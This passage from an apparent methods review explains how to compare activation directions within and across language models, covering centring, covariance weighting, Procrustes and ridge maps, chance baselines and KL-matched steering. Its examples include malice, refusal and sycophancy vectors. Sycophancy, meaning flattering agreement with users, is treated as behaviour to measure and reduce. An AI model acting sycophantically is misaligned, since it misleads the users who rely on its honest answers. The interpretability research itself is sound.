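In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026), the average cosine between 2,000 raw GPT-2 vectors was .997. After centring and whitening, the average was close to zero, and over 30% of 70 tests for social bias in word vectors changed from significant to non-significant or the reverse. A "malice vector" made by averaging activations on malicious replies, without subtracting the average for ordinary replies, could therefore have a cosine near 1 with almost any other average from the same model.

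Centring also matters when estimating Σ. Without it, the matrix contains an extra term mmᵀ, where m is the average activation. If activations in the two-dimensional example averaged (0, 50), this term would change the weighted cosine between the two probes from +.83 to −.99.

Some researchers may instead centre a set of directions, subtracting the average persona vector from each to remove what they share. This creates negative cosines. If K equally long vectors start out perpendicular, the cosine between any two becomes −1/(K − 1), which is −.5 for three vectors and −.11 for ten.

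### Estimating the covariance from few examples

At a width of 4,096, Σ has 8.4 million distinct entries, and researchers often extract directions from only a few hundred examples. A sample that small is still workable for comparing two given probes, because the weighted cosine needs only the variances and covariance of their scores. With 400 independent examples, a correlation of .83 has a standard error of about .015.

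A researcher should not simplify Σ by keeping only the variance of each coordinate. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte did this for a set of general language benchmarks, R² fell from .94 to .002. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards equal variance in every direction, left R² at .94.

Mean differences are harder because their weighting needs Σ⁻¹. Even with somewhat more examples than dimensions, the smallest estimated variances are much too small, so their reciprocals are much too large. Adding λ to the diagonal helps, but the choice of λ can then determine the result. For the mean differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the weighted cosine is −.83 without λ and +.51 when λ equals the average variance. The weighted cosine approaches the plain cosine of +.80 as λ grows further. A researcher also can't take a value of λ from another model, because variances can differ greatly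 between models. The average variance per dimension in Sadeghi and Becker's data was about .01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma.

Knowing Σ exactly would not solve the problem, because inverse weighting also changes the effect of noise in the mean differences. It makes every dimension contribute equally to the noise, including the thousands in which activations hardly vary. With m examples per group in each half of the data, split-half agreement becomes about

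z² / (z² + 2d/m),

where z is the distance between the groups along the best possible probe, in standard deviations. Suppose that z is 3, which corresponds to an AUROC of .98. At width 4,096, with 100 examples per group in each half, the agreement is only .10, and raising it to .90 would take about 8,200 examples per group in each half. This may help to explain why probe weights were less repeatable than mean differences in Said and colleagues' study.

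Weighting the cosine also changes the chance baseline. For differences between randomly divided groups, the standard deviation of the cosine falls from 1/√k, where k is the effective dimension, to 1/√d, which is .016 at this width. An agreement of .10 would be more than six standard deviations above chance, even though both directions consist mostly of noise. Reliability ceilings and chance baselines computed with the plain cosine therefore do not apply to a weighted one.

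## Comparing directions from different models

All the measures so far pair each entry of one direction with the entry at the same position in the other, which makes sense only if both directions use the same coordinates. Directions from the same layer of one network do, and directions from two fine-tuned copies of one base model mostly do. Independently trained models use different coordinates, so a researcher first has to estimate a mapping from one model's coordinates to the other's. This step is risky because a flexible enough mapping can make any two directions agree.

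### When the raw cosine is informative

If two models store the same information and differ only by a random rotation, the cosine between their directions for one concept has the same distribution as the cosine between two random directions. Two unrelated concepts would also give this distribution, so a researcher should expect a raw cosine near zero whether or not the concepts match. If the models have different widths, the cosine is undefined.

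Fine-tuned copies are a middle case. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) took 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine between every pair of token vectors in each model, and correlated the resulting tables between models. For Llama 3 base models and their instruction-tuned versions, the correlation was always close to 1, so fine-tuning barely changed how the token vectors lie relative to one another. The axes may still have rotated, because applying the same rotation to every vector in one model would leave its table of cosines unchanged.

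A more direct check is to run the same neutral texts through both copies and correlate each coordinate in one with the same coordinate in the other. High correlations at the layer being compared would justify using the raw cosine for that pair of models.

### Fitting a rotation

The standard way to translate between two sets of coordinates is orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation or reflection that best maps one set of vectors onto another. For models A and B, it works as follows:

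1. Choose n texts as anchor data and run them through both models. Record one activation per text at a chosen layer of each model, giving a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ.
2. Subtract each model's average activation.
3. Compute M = Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ, a table of how strongly each coordinate of B varies with each coordinate of A.
4. Factor the table as M = USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. U and V contain perpendicular directions, and S contains the amount of stretching along each.
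5. Drop the stretching, which leaves R = UVᵀ.
6. Carry A's direction v across as Rv, and take its cosine with B's own direction.

To see why this R is the best choice, expand the total squared error on the anchors:

Σ‖Raᵢ − bᵢ‖² = Σ‖aᵢ‖² + Σ‖bᵢ‖² − 2Σ bᵢ · Raᵢ.

A rotation preserves lengths, so only the last term depends on R. That term is largest when R = UVᵀ, which makes Σ bᵢ · Raᵢ equal to the sum of the singular values in S.

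In the toy example from the first section, storing the same quantities in reverse order lowered the cosine between two matching directions to 0.2. With enough anchors, Procrustes alignment would find the matrix that swaps the first and third coordinates, and the cosine would rise to 1.

Li and Ni measured how much such a rotation can matter in real networks. They trained the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from several seeds and measured the reliability of each coordinate in its last hidden layer. A coordinate's reliability is the share of its variation between images that would reappear in a network trained from another seed. Without alignment, reliability was .003. After they fitted a rotation on half of the test images, reliability on the other half was .813. The networks had learned much the same features, but comparing their original coordinates showed almost none of this similarity.

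The held-out images make this good evidence that the rotation was real. But the networks had the same architecture and training data, and both halves of the images contained the same 100 classes. The result therefore covers only new examples of familiar categories, and a persona trait that never occurs in the anchor texts is a harder case.

#### Models of different widths

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses the same formula for models of different widths. M is then rectangular, and R first projects A's vectors onto a subspace that has a counterpart in B, then acts as a pure rotation within that subspace. The subspace has at most as many dimensions as the narrower model, and at most n − 1 if there are few anchors.

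The mapping removes any part of a direction that lies outside the subspace. The cosine does not measure this loss because it does not depend on length. If only 30% of a direction's squared length lies inside the subspace, the mapped vector can still have a cosine of 1 with B's direction, even though the other 70% has no counterpart. The length that remains after the mapping is therefore worth reporting alongside the cosine.

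### Ridge maps and the two transfer rules

Models may also differ by more than a rotation, since one may spread activations widely along a direction where the other keeps them close together. A linear map can stretch and shear the space as well as turn it. The usual method is ridge regression, which minimises

Σ‖Maᵢ − bᵢ‖² + λ‖M‖²,

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M and the constant λ discourages large ones. The solution is M = (Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹, and M can have any shape, so unequal widths cause no difficulty.

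Once a map can stretch, mean differences and probes need separate transfer rules. Sadeghi and Becker write them as

δ_B = M_{A→B} δ_A for a steering direction, and w_B = (M_{B→A})ᵀ w_A for a probe.

A steering direction is a displacement, so multiplying it by the matrix M_{A→B} transfers it from model A to model B. A probe direction transfers differently because a probe scores activations. To score one of B's activations, h_B, with A's probe, w_A, a researcher maps h_B into A's coordinates and applies the probe there. The score is w_A · (M_{B→A} h_B) plus a constant. The product equals (M_{B→A}ᵀ w_A) · h_B, so the probe's direction in B is M_{B→A}ᵀ w_A.

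The toy model shows why probes and displacements need different transformation rules. Doubling its first coordinate correctly changes the probe from (.5, 1, 0) to (.25, 1, 0). Transforming the probe as a displacement would instead give (1, 1, 0), in which the first coordinate has four times its correct weight.

The two rules give the same result for a rotation, because the transpose of the reverse rotation is the forward rotation. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use a Procrustes map as a control. They also fit the forward and reverse ridge maps separately, because neither is the inverse of the other.

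### How a fitted map creates agreement

Any unit vector can be turned onto any other. If u and v are two different unit vectors, the matrix

R = I − 2(u − v)(u − v)ᵀ / ‖u − v‖²

is a reflection that sends u exactly to v. A team that chose its rotation by matching two malice directions, and then reported a cosine of 1 between them, would have learned nothing about malice.

Adding anchors helps less than one might expect, because high-dimensional spaces leave so much freedom. Take n random vectors of width d for one model and n unrelated random vectors for the other, then fit a Procrustes rotation. A random-matrix calculation gives the average cosine on the anchors as about 1 − n/(4d) when there are no more anchors than dimensions. With many more anchors than dimensions, it falls to about .85√(d/n). At width 4,096 this gives:

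| Random anchors | Average cosine on the anchors | Average cosine on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | .99 | 0 |
| 1,000 | .94 | 0 |
| 4,096 | .75 | 0 |
| 40,960 | .27 | 0 |
| 409,600 | .08 | 0 |

With a thousand anchors, two models with nothing in common would match on the anchors, and only there, almost closely enough to meet psychology's cut-off for equality.

A linear map is worse, because it can match the two directions exactly by construction. If there are fewer anchors than dimensions and A's activations for them are linearly independent, unpenalised regression maps each of those activations exactly to B's activation for the same anchor. Suppose the anchors include the malicious and ordinary replies from which both teams computed their mean differences. Because the map is linear, it also sends A's mean difference exactly to B's, so the cosine is 1 even if neither model represents malice.

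### What psychologists found about rotating factors

Psychologists have faced a smaller version of this problem for decades, because two analyses can describe the same factors along different axes. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* therefore advises researchers to rotate one group's solution towards the other's before judging similarity. Ten Berge (1979), in *A comparison of factor-matching techniques*, describes factor-matching as rotating results from different studies "to maximal agreement". But Procrustes rotation maximises the congruence coefficient, as Lovik and colleagues point out, and researchers then report that same coefficient as evidence of similarity.

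The obvious way to study chance agreement is to match unrelated factors. Nesselroade and Baltes did this with random data in 1970, and Korth and Tucker published simulated distributions of chance coefficients in 1975. Broadbooks and Elmore (1983), in *An Investigation of the Sampling Distribution of the Congruence Coefficient*, simulated the simpler case of one factor per sample, where there is nothing to rotate. When the true congruence was zero, the coefficient varied no more than an ordinary correlation would. Standard significance tests are therefore safe in that case, but not after a rotation chosen to maximise the coefficient.

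#### Chance levels after rotation

*The Main Dimensions of Sport Personality Traits* (De Vries, 2020) uses .75 as the minimum congruence after Procrustes rotation, drawing on two estimates of how high congruence can go by chance. A simulation put the limit at .73, and a comparison of real data with 1,000 randomly generated coefficients put it at about .75.

A single limit cannot suit every design, though. In factor analysis, the items serve as anchors and the factors are the dimensions, so the formula for random vectors applies again. For random loadings, it gives an average congruence of about .35 with 30 items and five factors, but only about .12 with De Vries's 321 adjectives and six factors. Individual coefficients can be well above these averages, but .75 is a much stricter test with 321 items than with 30.

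Fountoulakis, Siamouli and colleagues (2014), in *Standardization of the NEO-PI-3 in the Greek general population*, computed the chance level for their own data. They gave a Big Five questionnaire with 30 subscales to 734 people and rotated the five factors towards American norms. The factor congruences were .94 to .97, each higher than 99% of those obtained by rotating random data. They also compared each subscale's five loadings with the American ones. Six of these coefficients, ranging from .87 to .93, exceeded 95% of the values from random rotations but not 99%. Without rotation, two unrelated lists of five random numbers would exceed .88 only about once in a hundred tries, so the fact that .93 fell short of the 99% level here gives some idea of how much rotation raises chance agreement.

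#### The dispute over Procrustes rotation

The Greek data also illustrate a long dispute about the method. Fountoulakis and colleagues first tried confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which subscales belong to which factor and test whether the data fit. The five-factor model fit poorly, with a comparative fit index of .618, well below the conventional minimum of .90. But Procrustes rotation of the same data suggested that the American factors had replicated well.

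McCrae and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Replicability of Factors in the Revised NEO Personality Inventory*, had found the same conflict in a sample of 229 adults. They blamed the confirmatory model, because many subscales relate to more than one factor, and proposed rotation towards a target instead. Sceptics can reply that rotating factors to make them agree will tend to produce agreement. More recently, *On Great Ape Personality Structure* (2026) recommends Procrustes rotation for comparing the personalities of different groups of apes, and defends it by arguing that keeping the axes perpendicular avoids overfitting.

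McCrae's side has a reasonable case for questionnaires. Rotation can fail to produce a match, as it did in the 1996 data, where no more than five factors replicated. A rotation in five dimensions also has only 10 adjustable numbers, and the Greek table had 150 loadings to fit, or 15 for each. At width 4,096, a rotation has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, and keeping 15 data values for each would take roughly 31,000 anchors. The psychologists' defence therefore does not apply to a rotation fitted between language models on a few hundred prompts.

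### Safeguards

The main protection is to keep the concept out of the anchors. For a malice direction, this means fitting the map on ordinary text not selected for malice, and certainly not on the replies used to extract the direction. Sadeghi and Becker fit their maps on neutral text without concept labels, so a transferred direction can work only if a map fitted to that text also aligns the directions that encode the concept in the two models.

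This precaution can make the mapping less reliable. If the anchors hardly vary along the concept's direction, they contain little information about where the map should send it. Ridge regression makes the problem worse by shrinking the parts of the map that the anchors determine poorly. A low cosine after mapping might then mean that the models represent the concept differently, or only that the anchors varied too little along its direction.

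To help separate these explanations, the researcher can also map directions for several other concepts that both models surely have, such as sentiment or verb tense, and that were not used to fit the map. If those mapped directions have cosines of .7 with their counterparts in the second model and malice has .1, the map is good and malice is the exception. If all the cosines are .1, the map is bad. The cosines for these held-out concepts act like a reliability ceiling, since malice should not be expected to match much better than concepts both models share.

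Murphy and Brostow fit each rotation on one set of words and test it on another. No word in one set shares a stem with a word in the other, because fitting a rotation on "elephants" would make "elephant" an easy test.

They also use a shuffled-pair control, in which they pair each word in one model with a random word in the other and then fit a rotation in the same way. This removes all correspondence in meaning but keeps the number of anchors and the shape of each model's data. The shape matters because even a shuffled fit tends to send A's high-variance directions towards B's high-variance directions. Two persona vectors that both lie along such directions could reach a moderate cosine from this alone, and a baseline of random directions would not account for this effect.

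### What transfers between models

#### Probes and steering directions

Sadeghi and Becker tested both transfer rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with directions for truthfulness and sentiment. With three models there are six ways to choose a source and a target, so two concepts give twelve cases. For probes, they measured how much of the above-chance performance survived:

ρ = (AUROC of the transferred probe − .5) / (AUROC of the target's own probe − .5).

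Transferred probes kept 81 to 91%. For steering, the share kept was the effect of the transferred mean difference divided by the effect of the target model's own mean difference, with the side effect on neutral text held fixed. Steering kept a smaller share than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. But by thresholds set in advance (.8 or more for strong sharing, less than .5 for weak), nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive.

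The two percentages are also on different scales. AUROC levels off as the groups move further apart, so a probe can lose much of the distance between them before its AUROC falls far. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of .97 and scores are normally distributed within each group, a transferred probe that keeps 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC keeps only 63 to 78% of the distance. Some of the gap between probing and steering may therefore come from the difference in scales. The evidence that models partly share concepts is stronger than the evidence that probing transfers between them better than steering does.

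#### Agreement up to a rotation

Murphy and Brostow studied a different kind of direction. For each word, they computed the vector at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. They call these J-lens vectors, after the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives used to compute them.

They first compared models without fitting a map between them, so a fitted rotation could not have created any agreement they found. In each model they computed the cosine between every pair of 1,456 words, then measured how similar the two models' tables of cosines were, on a scale where unrelated tables score 0 and proportional ones score 1. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, agreement rose from .50 at the first layer to .78 in late layers. Shuffling the words reduced it to .002. However, agreement was already .64 for the vectors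 that models use to score words at the output, which involve no intermediate layers.

Next they fitted rotations between language models on 6,000 words and steered with 300 others. The rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of a ridge map, which could also stretch and shear. The 92% is relative to the ridge map, not to the target model's own vectors, so it shows how little stretching and shearing add. This suggests that the stretching between these models is modest, at least for word vectors.

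Rotations also worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and mapped it into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-2B using a rotation computed from 1,446 other words. When they added the rotated vector while Qwen processed a photograph of a dog, its answer changed from "dog" to "elephant".

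Each word vector in Murphy and Brostow's results is defined by a word that both models can produce. No single word defines malice or refusal, so the results do not show that persona vectors would fit the same rotation.

#### Borrowing labels and steering vectors

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) use maps between models to interpret a new model with the labelled features of an old one. The labelled features come from a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B and have descriptions such as "chess-related terminology". They fitted maps to other models on 500,000 passages of general text and kept another 500,000 for testing. Of the five methods they tried for fitting the maps, including linear regression, Procrustes did best at both finding related features and steering.

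In a search of Llama models for the chess feature, the best matches responded to passages about chess. Such a search is useful for exploring an unfamiliar model, but it only ranks candidates, like the factor matching that Lovik and colleagues tested. In a model with no proper chess feature, the best match might be a feature for board games.

Lee and colleagues fitted their map by least squares on the output vectors of 100,000 tokens, without using activations, and applied it to steering vectors from intermediate layers. Vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 could steer the 8B version on behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. The method depends on a common vocabulary, so they compared models only within a family, and they assume that those models' training data largely overlapped. Even so, the Gemma 2 models' token vectors were much less similar to each other than those of most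 other models.

### Choosing which layers to compare

A model with 32 layers and one with 48 have no layers that obviously correspond, so researchers commonly match layers by relative depth. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, used layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma, both about 44% of the way through the model.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested this assumption in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026). They trained a small network to learn which layers correspond, using 42 ordered pairs drawn from seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Early layers mostly corresponded to early layers and late layers to late layers, which supports the usual practice. But each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers, and restricting it to one source layer made retrieval worse.

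The advantage of a learned layer map over relative depth depends on the measure. For models of similar size, the learned map scored .833 on finding the correct match at the first attempt, compared with .727 for relative depth. On another retrieval measure, the scores were .455 and .447. Relative depth is a reasonable choice for comparing two directions, especially if the researcher chooses it before seeing any cosines. If the match at one layer is weak, the researcher should also check the neighbouring layers, and the chance baseline must then include the same search.

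Having too few anchors probably also hurt Command-V, an existing method that matches layers by relative depth too but fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers. In their comparison, it scored .541, while the version with one feature map for all layers scored .727. The training set had at most 1,030 conversations, fewer than the width of any of the models, so each regression probably fitted its anchors too closely. The shared map had many more examples because it was trained on every layer at once. But the shared version also included a small nonlinear network, which may account for some of the difference.

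### Rotated axes inside one model

Rotation can also cause confusion within a single model. Some behaviours involve several directions, as refusal seems to, and a researcher may describe them with a set of perpendicular axes. Suppose one extraction gives the axes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a second gives (.71, .71, 0) and (−.71, .71, 0). No axis from the first has a cosine above .71 with any axis from the second, yet both pairs span the same plane and so can describe the same directions.

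When two principal components account for nearly equal variance, a small change in the sample can rotate them by a large angle within the plane they span. Mean-difference directions are less prone to this because the labels determine each one separately.

Principal angles compare the subspaces themselves. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first and second subspaces, respectively, the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the principal angles.

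In the example, both angles are zero. If the second plane were spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, .71, .71), the angles would be 0 and 45 degrees, because the planes would share one direction and differ in the other. The average squared cosine would be .75, the kind of overlap Nadaf reported for persona subspaces.

Procrustes alignment rotates one set of axes within its own subspace to match another set as closely as possible. After this rotation, the average cosine between matched axes equals the average cosine of the principal angles. Any remaining disagreement means that the subspace itself has tilted. For example, De Vries's study split the respondents in half 500 times, extracted six components from each half and rotated them to match. The average congruences ranged from .94 for the first component down to .68 for the last. Because the rotation had already corrected for axes turned within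 the subspace, such turning cannot explain why the last component was unstable.

The chance level rises with the number of dimensions in the subspaces. For two random k-dimensional subspaces in a space of width d, the average squared cosine is k/d. At width 4,096, it is .001 for four dimensions and .024 for a hundred. The best-matching pair of directions will match much more closely than average, with a cosine of about .31 for a hundred dimensions, so reporting only the smallest angle is misleading. Two subspaces that each have more than half the dimensions of the space must share some directions exactly.

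Whether rotated axes matter depends on the claim. If one team says that erasing a subspace removes refusal, another team only needs to find the same subspace to replicate the finding. If the first team says that one axis represents citing policy and another represents asking for missing context, the second team needs to find the same axes too.

Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, argue that some axes are more natural than others, even though the subspace does not single them out. They compare a text with paraphrases that keep its meaning and with edits that change its meaning. They then look for a set of directions, or atoms, that barely respond to the paraphrases and can describe each change of meaning with only a few atoms.

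This requirement can determine the axes. If some edits change only the tense of a sentence and others only add a negation, the resulting shifts in activation lie along two lines, and axes along those lines describe each edit with one number. Axes turned by 45 degrees would span the same plane, but every edit would need two numbers. If every edit changed both tense and negation, in varying proportions, no pair of axes would describe each edit with one number.

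Testing whether axes replicate across training runs requires two comparisons. Principal angles compare the subspaces, and cosines compare individual atoms after pairing them and allowing for flipped signs. Runs that start from the same subspace may end in similar ones partly because they never moved far. Agreement between their atoms is convincing only if each run started with different axes within that subspace.

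## Checking whether the two directions do the same thing

A researcher has to steer with both directions to find out whether they change a model's behaviour in the same way, because neither a high cosine nor a low one is conclusive.

### Exchanging the directions

Suppose one team extracted a malice direction from dataset A and another team extracted one from dataset B. The researcher steers with each direction on held-out prompts from both datasets and on text unrelated to malice. If the directions are interchangeable, the B direction should work as well as the A direction on A's prompts, and vice versa, and both should disturb the unrelated text in similar ways.

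Nguyen and colleagues ran such an exchange with their vectors for mentioning a planted hint. The effect of a transferred vector depended mostly on which question set they applied it to. Across question sets, this effect had a correlation of .97 with the effect of the vector built for the test set, but only .22 with the transferred vector's effect on its own set. Some of the .97 came from noise, because they measured both effects on the same questions. Measuring them on separate halves of the questions lowered the correlation to .75. In Gemma-3 12B, even the BBH vector raised mentions of the hint on MMLU, though its cosine with the MMLU vector was .04.

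The same pattern would appear if adding any vector of that size raised mentions on MMLU, so an exchange needs random directions as a control. It also needs an effect large enough to compare. In Gemma-3 4B, steering did almost nothing for the professor hint on any question set, so two vectors could give matching results there only because neither had much effect.

Averages can also hide differences between two vectors. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma-3 12B on GPQA with the professor hint, 22% of replies started to mention the hint and 16% stopped, a net gain of 6 points. Another vector could produce the same net gain by changing different replies, and only a prompt-by-prompt comparison would reveal this.

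### Matching the size of the intervention

Both directions should push the model equally hard, or the stronger push will look like the better direction. Giving them the same length doesn't guarantee this, because a model can be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Alam and colleagues (2026) added ten random vectors of one fixed length to Qwen 3 32B and measured the log odds that it would agree with the user. The vectors lowered the log odds by .76 on average, with a standard deviation of .91 across vectors.

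Luo and colleagues instead match directions by how much they change the model's output. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

where p and q are the next-token probabilities without and with steering. It is 0 when the two are identical. For each direction, they search for the strength at which the average divergence on neutral prompts lies between .09 and .11. The behaviour score plays no part in the search.

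For a small push there is a simple formula. Let v be the direction, c the strength and κ the KL divergence. Let s be the behaviour score and ∇s its gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to a small shift in each direction. Then

κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv and Δs ≈ c vᵀ∇s.

Solving the first expression for c and substituting it into the second gives

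Δs ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv).

Suppose two directions of length 1 have vᵀ∇s equal to 2 and 1, and vᵀFv equal to 4 and 1. At equal length, the first appears twice as effective as the second, but it also disturbs the output four times as much, so the two have the same effect when scaled to equal KL.

The fraction in the formula is proportional to a weighted cosine between v and F⁻¹∇s, the direction that changes the score most for a given disturbance. Two directions with equal effects at matched KL therefore make the same weighted angle with F⁻¹∇s, but they need not be close to each other.

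*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines steering efficiency as the change in the target probability divided by the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts. When the steering strength c is small, the effect grows in proportion to c and the divergence in proportion to c², so halving the strength doubles the efficiency. Dividing by the square root of the divergence would remove this dependence on strength. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) instead uses a KL limit to set the steering strength.

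Matching two directions by KL divergence depends on which neutral prompts are used. The directions could have the same average divergence even though one mainly disturbs code and the other mainly disturbs dialogue, so a researcher still has to check what each one disturbs.

### Why behaviour cannot single out a direction

In February 2026, Venkatesh and Kurapath argued that no test of a model's outputs can identify a unique steering vector. Near a given activation, the output logits o change almost linearly:

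o ≈ o₀ + αJv,

where α is the strength and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If later layers ignore some vector v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv and both vectors have the same effect. Adding a v₀ that is perpendicular to v and three times as long would lower the cosine with v to .32 without changing the output.

The argument requires directions that J maps to zero. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every activation coordinate. It has far more rows than columns, so there may be no direction that it maps exactly to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that in practice only a few dimensions matter much. As evidence, they find that activations vary appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But they used 200 prompts, and with one activation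 per prompt the count could not have exceeded 199. Low variance along a dimension also doesn't mean that a shift along it would have little effect on later layers, and they acknowledge that they did not check this. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a component that has no effect on one prompt may matter on another.

#### The perturbation experiments

They tested the idea on both models with mean-difference directions for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added random perpendicular vectors to each direction and used classifiers to score the steered text for the trait. The scores differed from those for the original direction by an average of .12 standard deviations in Llama and .13 in Qwen, below their .2 threshold for a negligible difference. However, the added vectors had length 1. If a mean difference has length 10, adding a vector of that size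 leaves a cosine of .995 with the original, so similar behaviour is to be expected. In another test, with different kinds of prompt, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about .7, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tried perturbations as long as the steering vector itself, which lowers the cosine to .71, and measured the logits directly. The perturbation moved Qwen's logits 85 to 105% as far as steering had moved them, and Llama's 54 to 84% as far. They stress that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits further, with the perturbation causing only .47 to .73 of that change. But a random vector is √2 times as far from the original as the perturbed vector is, so a model equally sensitive to every direction would give a ratio of .71. Qwen's ratios were .67 to .73. The perturbed vectors were therefore not equivalent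 to the originals, even if the trait classifiers could hardly distinguish them.

Their conclusion holds even though the experiments are weak. If the model ignored or nearly ignored some components, different vectors would behave alike, and an output test can't show which of them the model uses to represent a concept. Training can also produce different vectors that behave alike. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), steering vectors trained for the same function from different random seeds had low cosine similarity with one another.

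### Ignored components and different routes

Two directions can have the same effect because they differ only in components that don't affect the model's output, or because they produce the same behaviour in different ways. To help tell which, a researcher can take the two interventions at matched strengths, c₁u and c₂v, steer with only their difference, c₁u − c₂v, and measure the KL divergence on a wide range of text. If the divergence is near zero, the difference has almost no effect on the output, and if it is large, the directions do different things to the model. The behaviour score can't replace KL in this test, because equal effects on the score cancel in the subtraction whatever their cause.

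Venkatesh and Kurapath compared each mean difference with the first principal component of the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −.54, yet the sentiment scores for the two directions differed by only .19 standard deviations. The model ignoring the components in which the two vectors differ can't explain this, because the principal component would then have had about half the effect of the mean difference, in the opposite direction. Either the rest of the principal component had a strong effect of its own, or the sentiment score was too insensitive to show a difference.

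#### Different directions, shared circuits

Directions that change the model in different ways at one layer may still work through the same components later. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, built refusal vectors by three methods, one using a difference of means and two using optimisation. The cosines between the vectors were only .10 to .42. For each vector, they found a circuit, a set of about 10% of the connections between the model's components, that recovered 85% of the steering effect. The circuits for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90%, and a circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

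This is good but coarse evidence of a shared route, because each connection runs between components as large as an attention head or a feed-forward block. Two vectors could send different information through the same connection.

#### Routes the model does not normally use

A direction can also act through a component that is inactive on ordinary text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen in activation patching, which copies part of the model's state from one input into another. Suppose the state has two coordinates. The first differs between inputs but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but stays at 0. Input A has the state (1, 0) and input B has (−1, 0). Copying A's value along the diagonal (.71, .71) into B changes B's state to (0, 1), which activates the second coordinate even though it was 0 for both inputs.

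A large effect is poor evidence that a direction is the one the model uses. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) trained one direction in a small Qwen model to change its verdict on movie reviews. Copying only the part of the state along that direction, just before the output, moved the verdict three times as far as copying the whole state. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state must have moved the verdict back by about twice the effect of copying the whole state. Across their experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the whole state's effect instead of to produce the largest effect possible.

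If two teams optimise vectors to produce the same behaviour, the vectors will almost certainly have similar effects on that behaviour, so this similarity is weak evidence that they represent the same concept.

### Role vectors that rival a sycophancy direction

Kelkar and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions that had similar effects, although nobody had trained them to. They compared a mean-difference direction, built from about 2,000 labelled pairs of sycophantic and honest answers, with published vectors for three sceptical roles: skeptic, devil's advocate and judge. Each role vector is the difference between the model's activations in that role and in its default persona. The test questions were about philosophy, and each prompt included the user's opinion.

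Subtracting the sycophancy direction lowered the log odds of agreeing with the user by .88 in Gemma 2 27B and 1.97 in Qwen 3 32B. On average, adding the role vectors produced 68% of that reduction in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. No role vector had a cosine above .17 in absolute value with the sycophancy direction.

The shared component is too small to explain this unless the models' response is far from proportional to the size of the push. In Qwen, the skeptic vector had a cosine of −.10 with the sycophancy direction, so adding it moved activations against that direction by only a tenth of the vector's length. In Gemma, the cosine was +.06, so the shared component pushed slightly towards sycophancy, yet sycophancy fell. Kelkar and colleagues still don't conclude that the mechanisms are separate, because the two vectors might affect the same circuits in later layers.

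The 98% is weaker evidence than it seems, because random vectors of the same length also lowered Qwen's log odds, by .76 when added and by 1.10 when subtracted. Part of every reduction in Qwen is therefore not specific to the direction used. The average role vector's effect was only 1.3 standard deviations beyond that of the random vectors in Qwen, compared with about 3 in Gemma. The agreement also depends on the measure. In Qwen, the judge vector had 86% of the sycophancy direction's effect on the log odds, but it reduced the share of sycophantic answers by only 4.4 points, compared with 20.9 for the sycophancy direction.

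### Why cosine can still predict the effect

Luo and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite result. They steered Qwen3-14B with the 960 baseline directions described earlier, all at matched KL, and compared each direction's effect with its cosine to their direction against sycophancy. Among the directions rebuilt after random label flips, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was .94. Among those drawn from the top eight principal components it was .84. The averages over all 960 were:

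| Average cosine | Effect, as a share of the original direction's |
|---|---|
| −.88 | −80% |
| −.49 | −17% |
| .00 | 29% |
| .30 | 73% |
| .49 | 85% |
| .69 | 91% |
| .90 | 97% |

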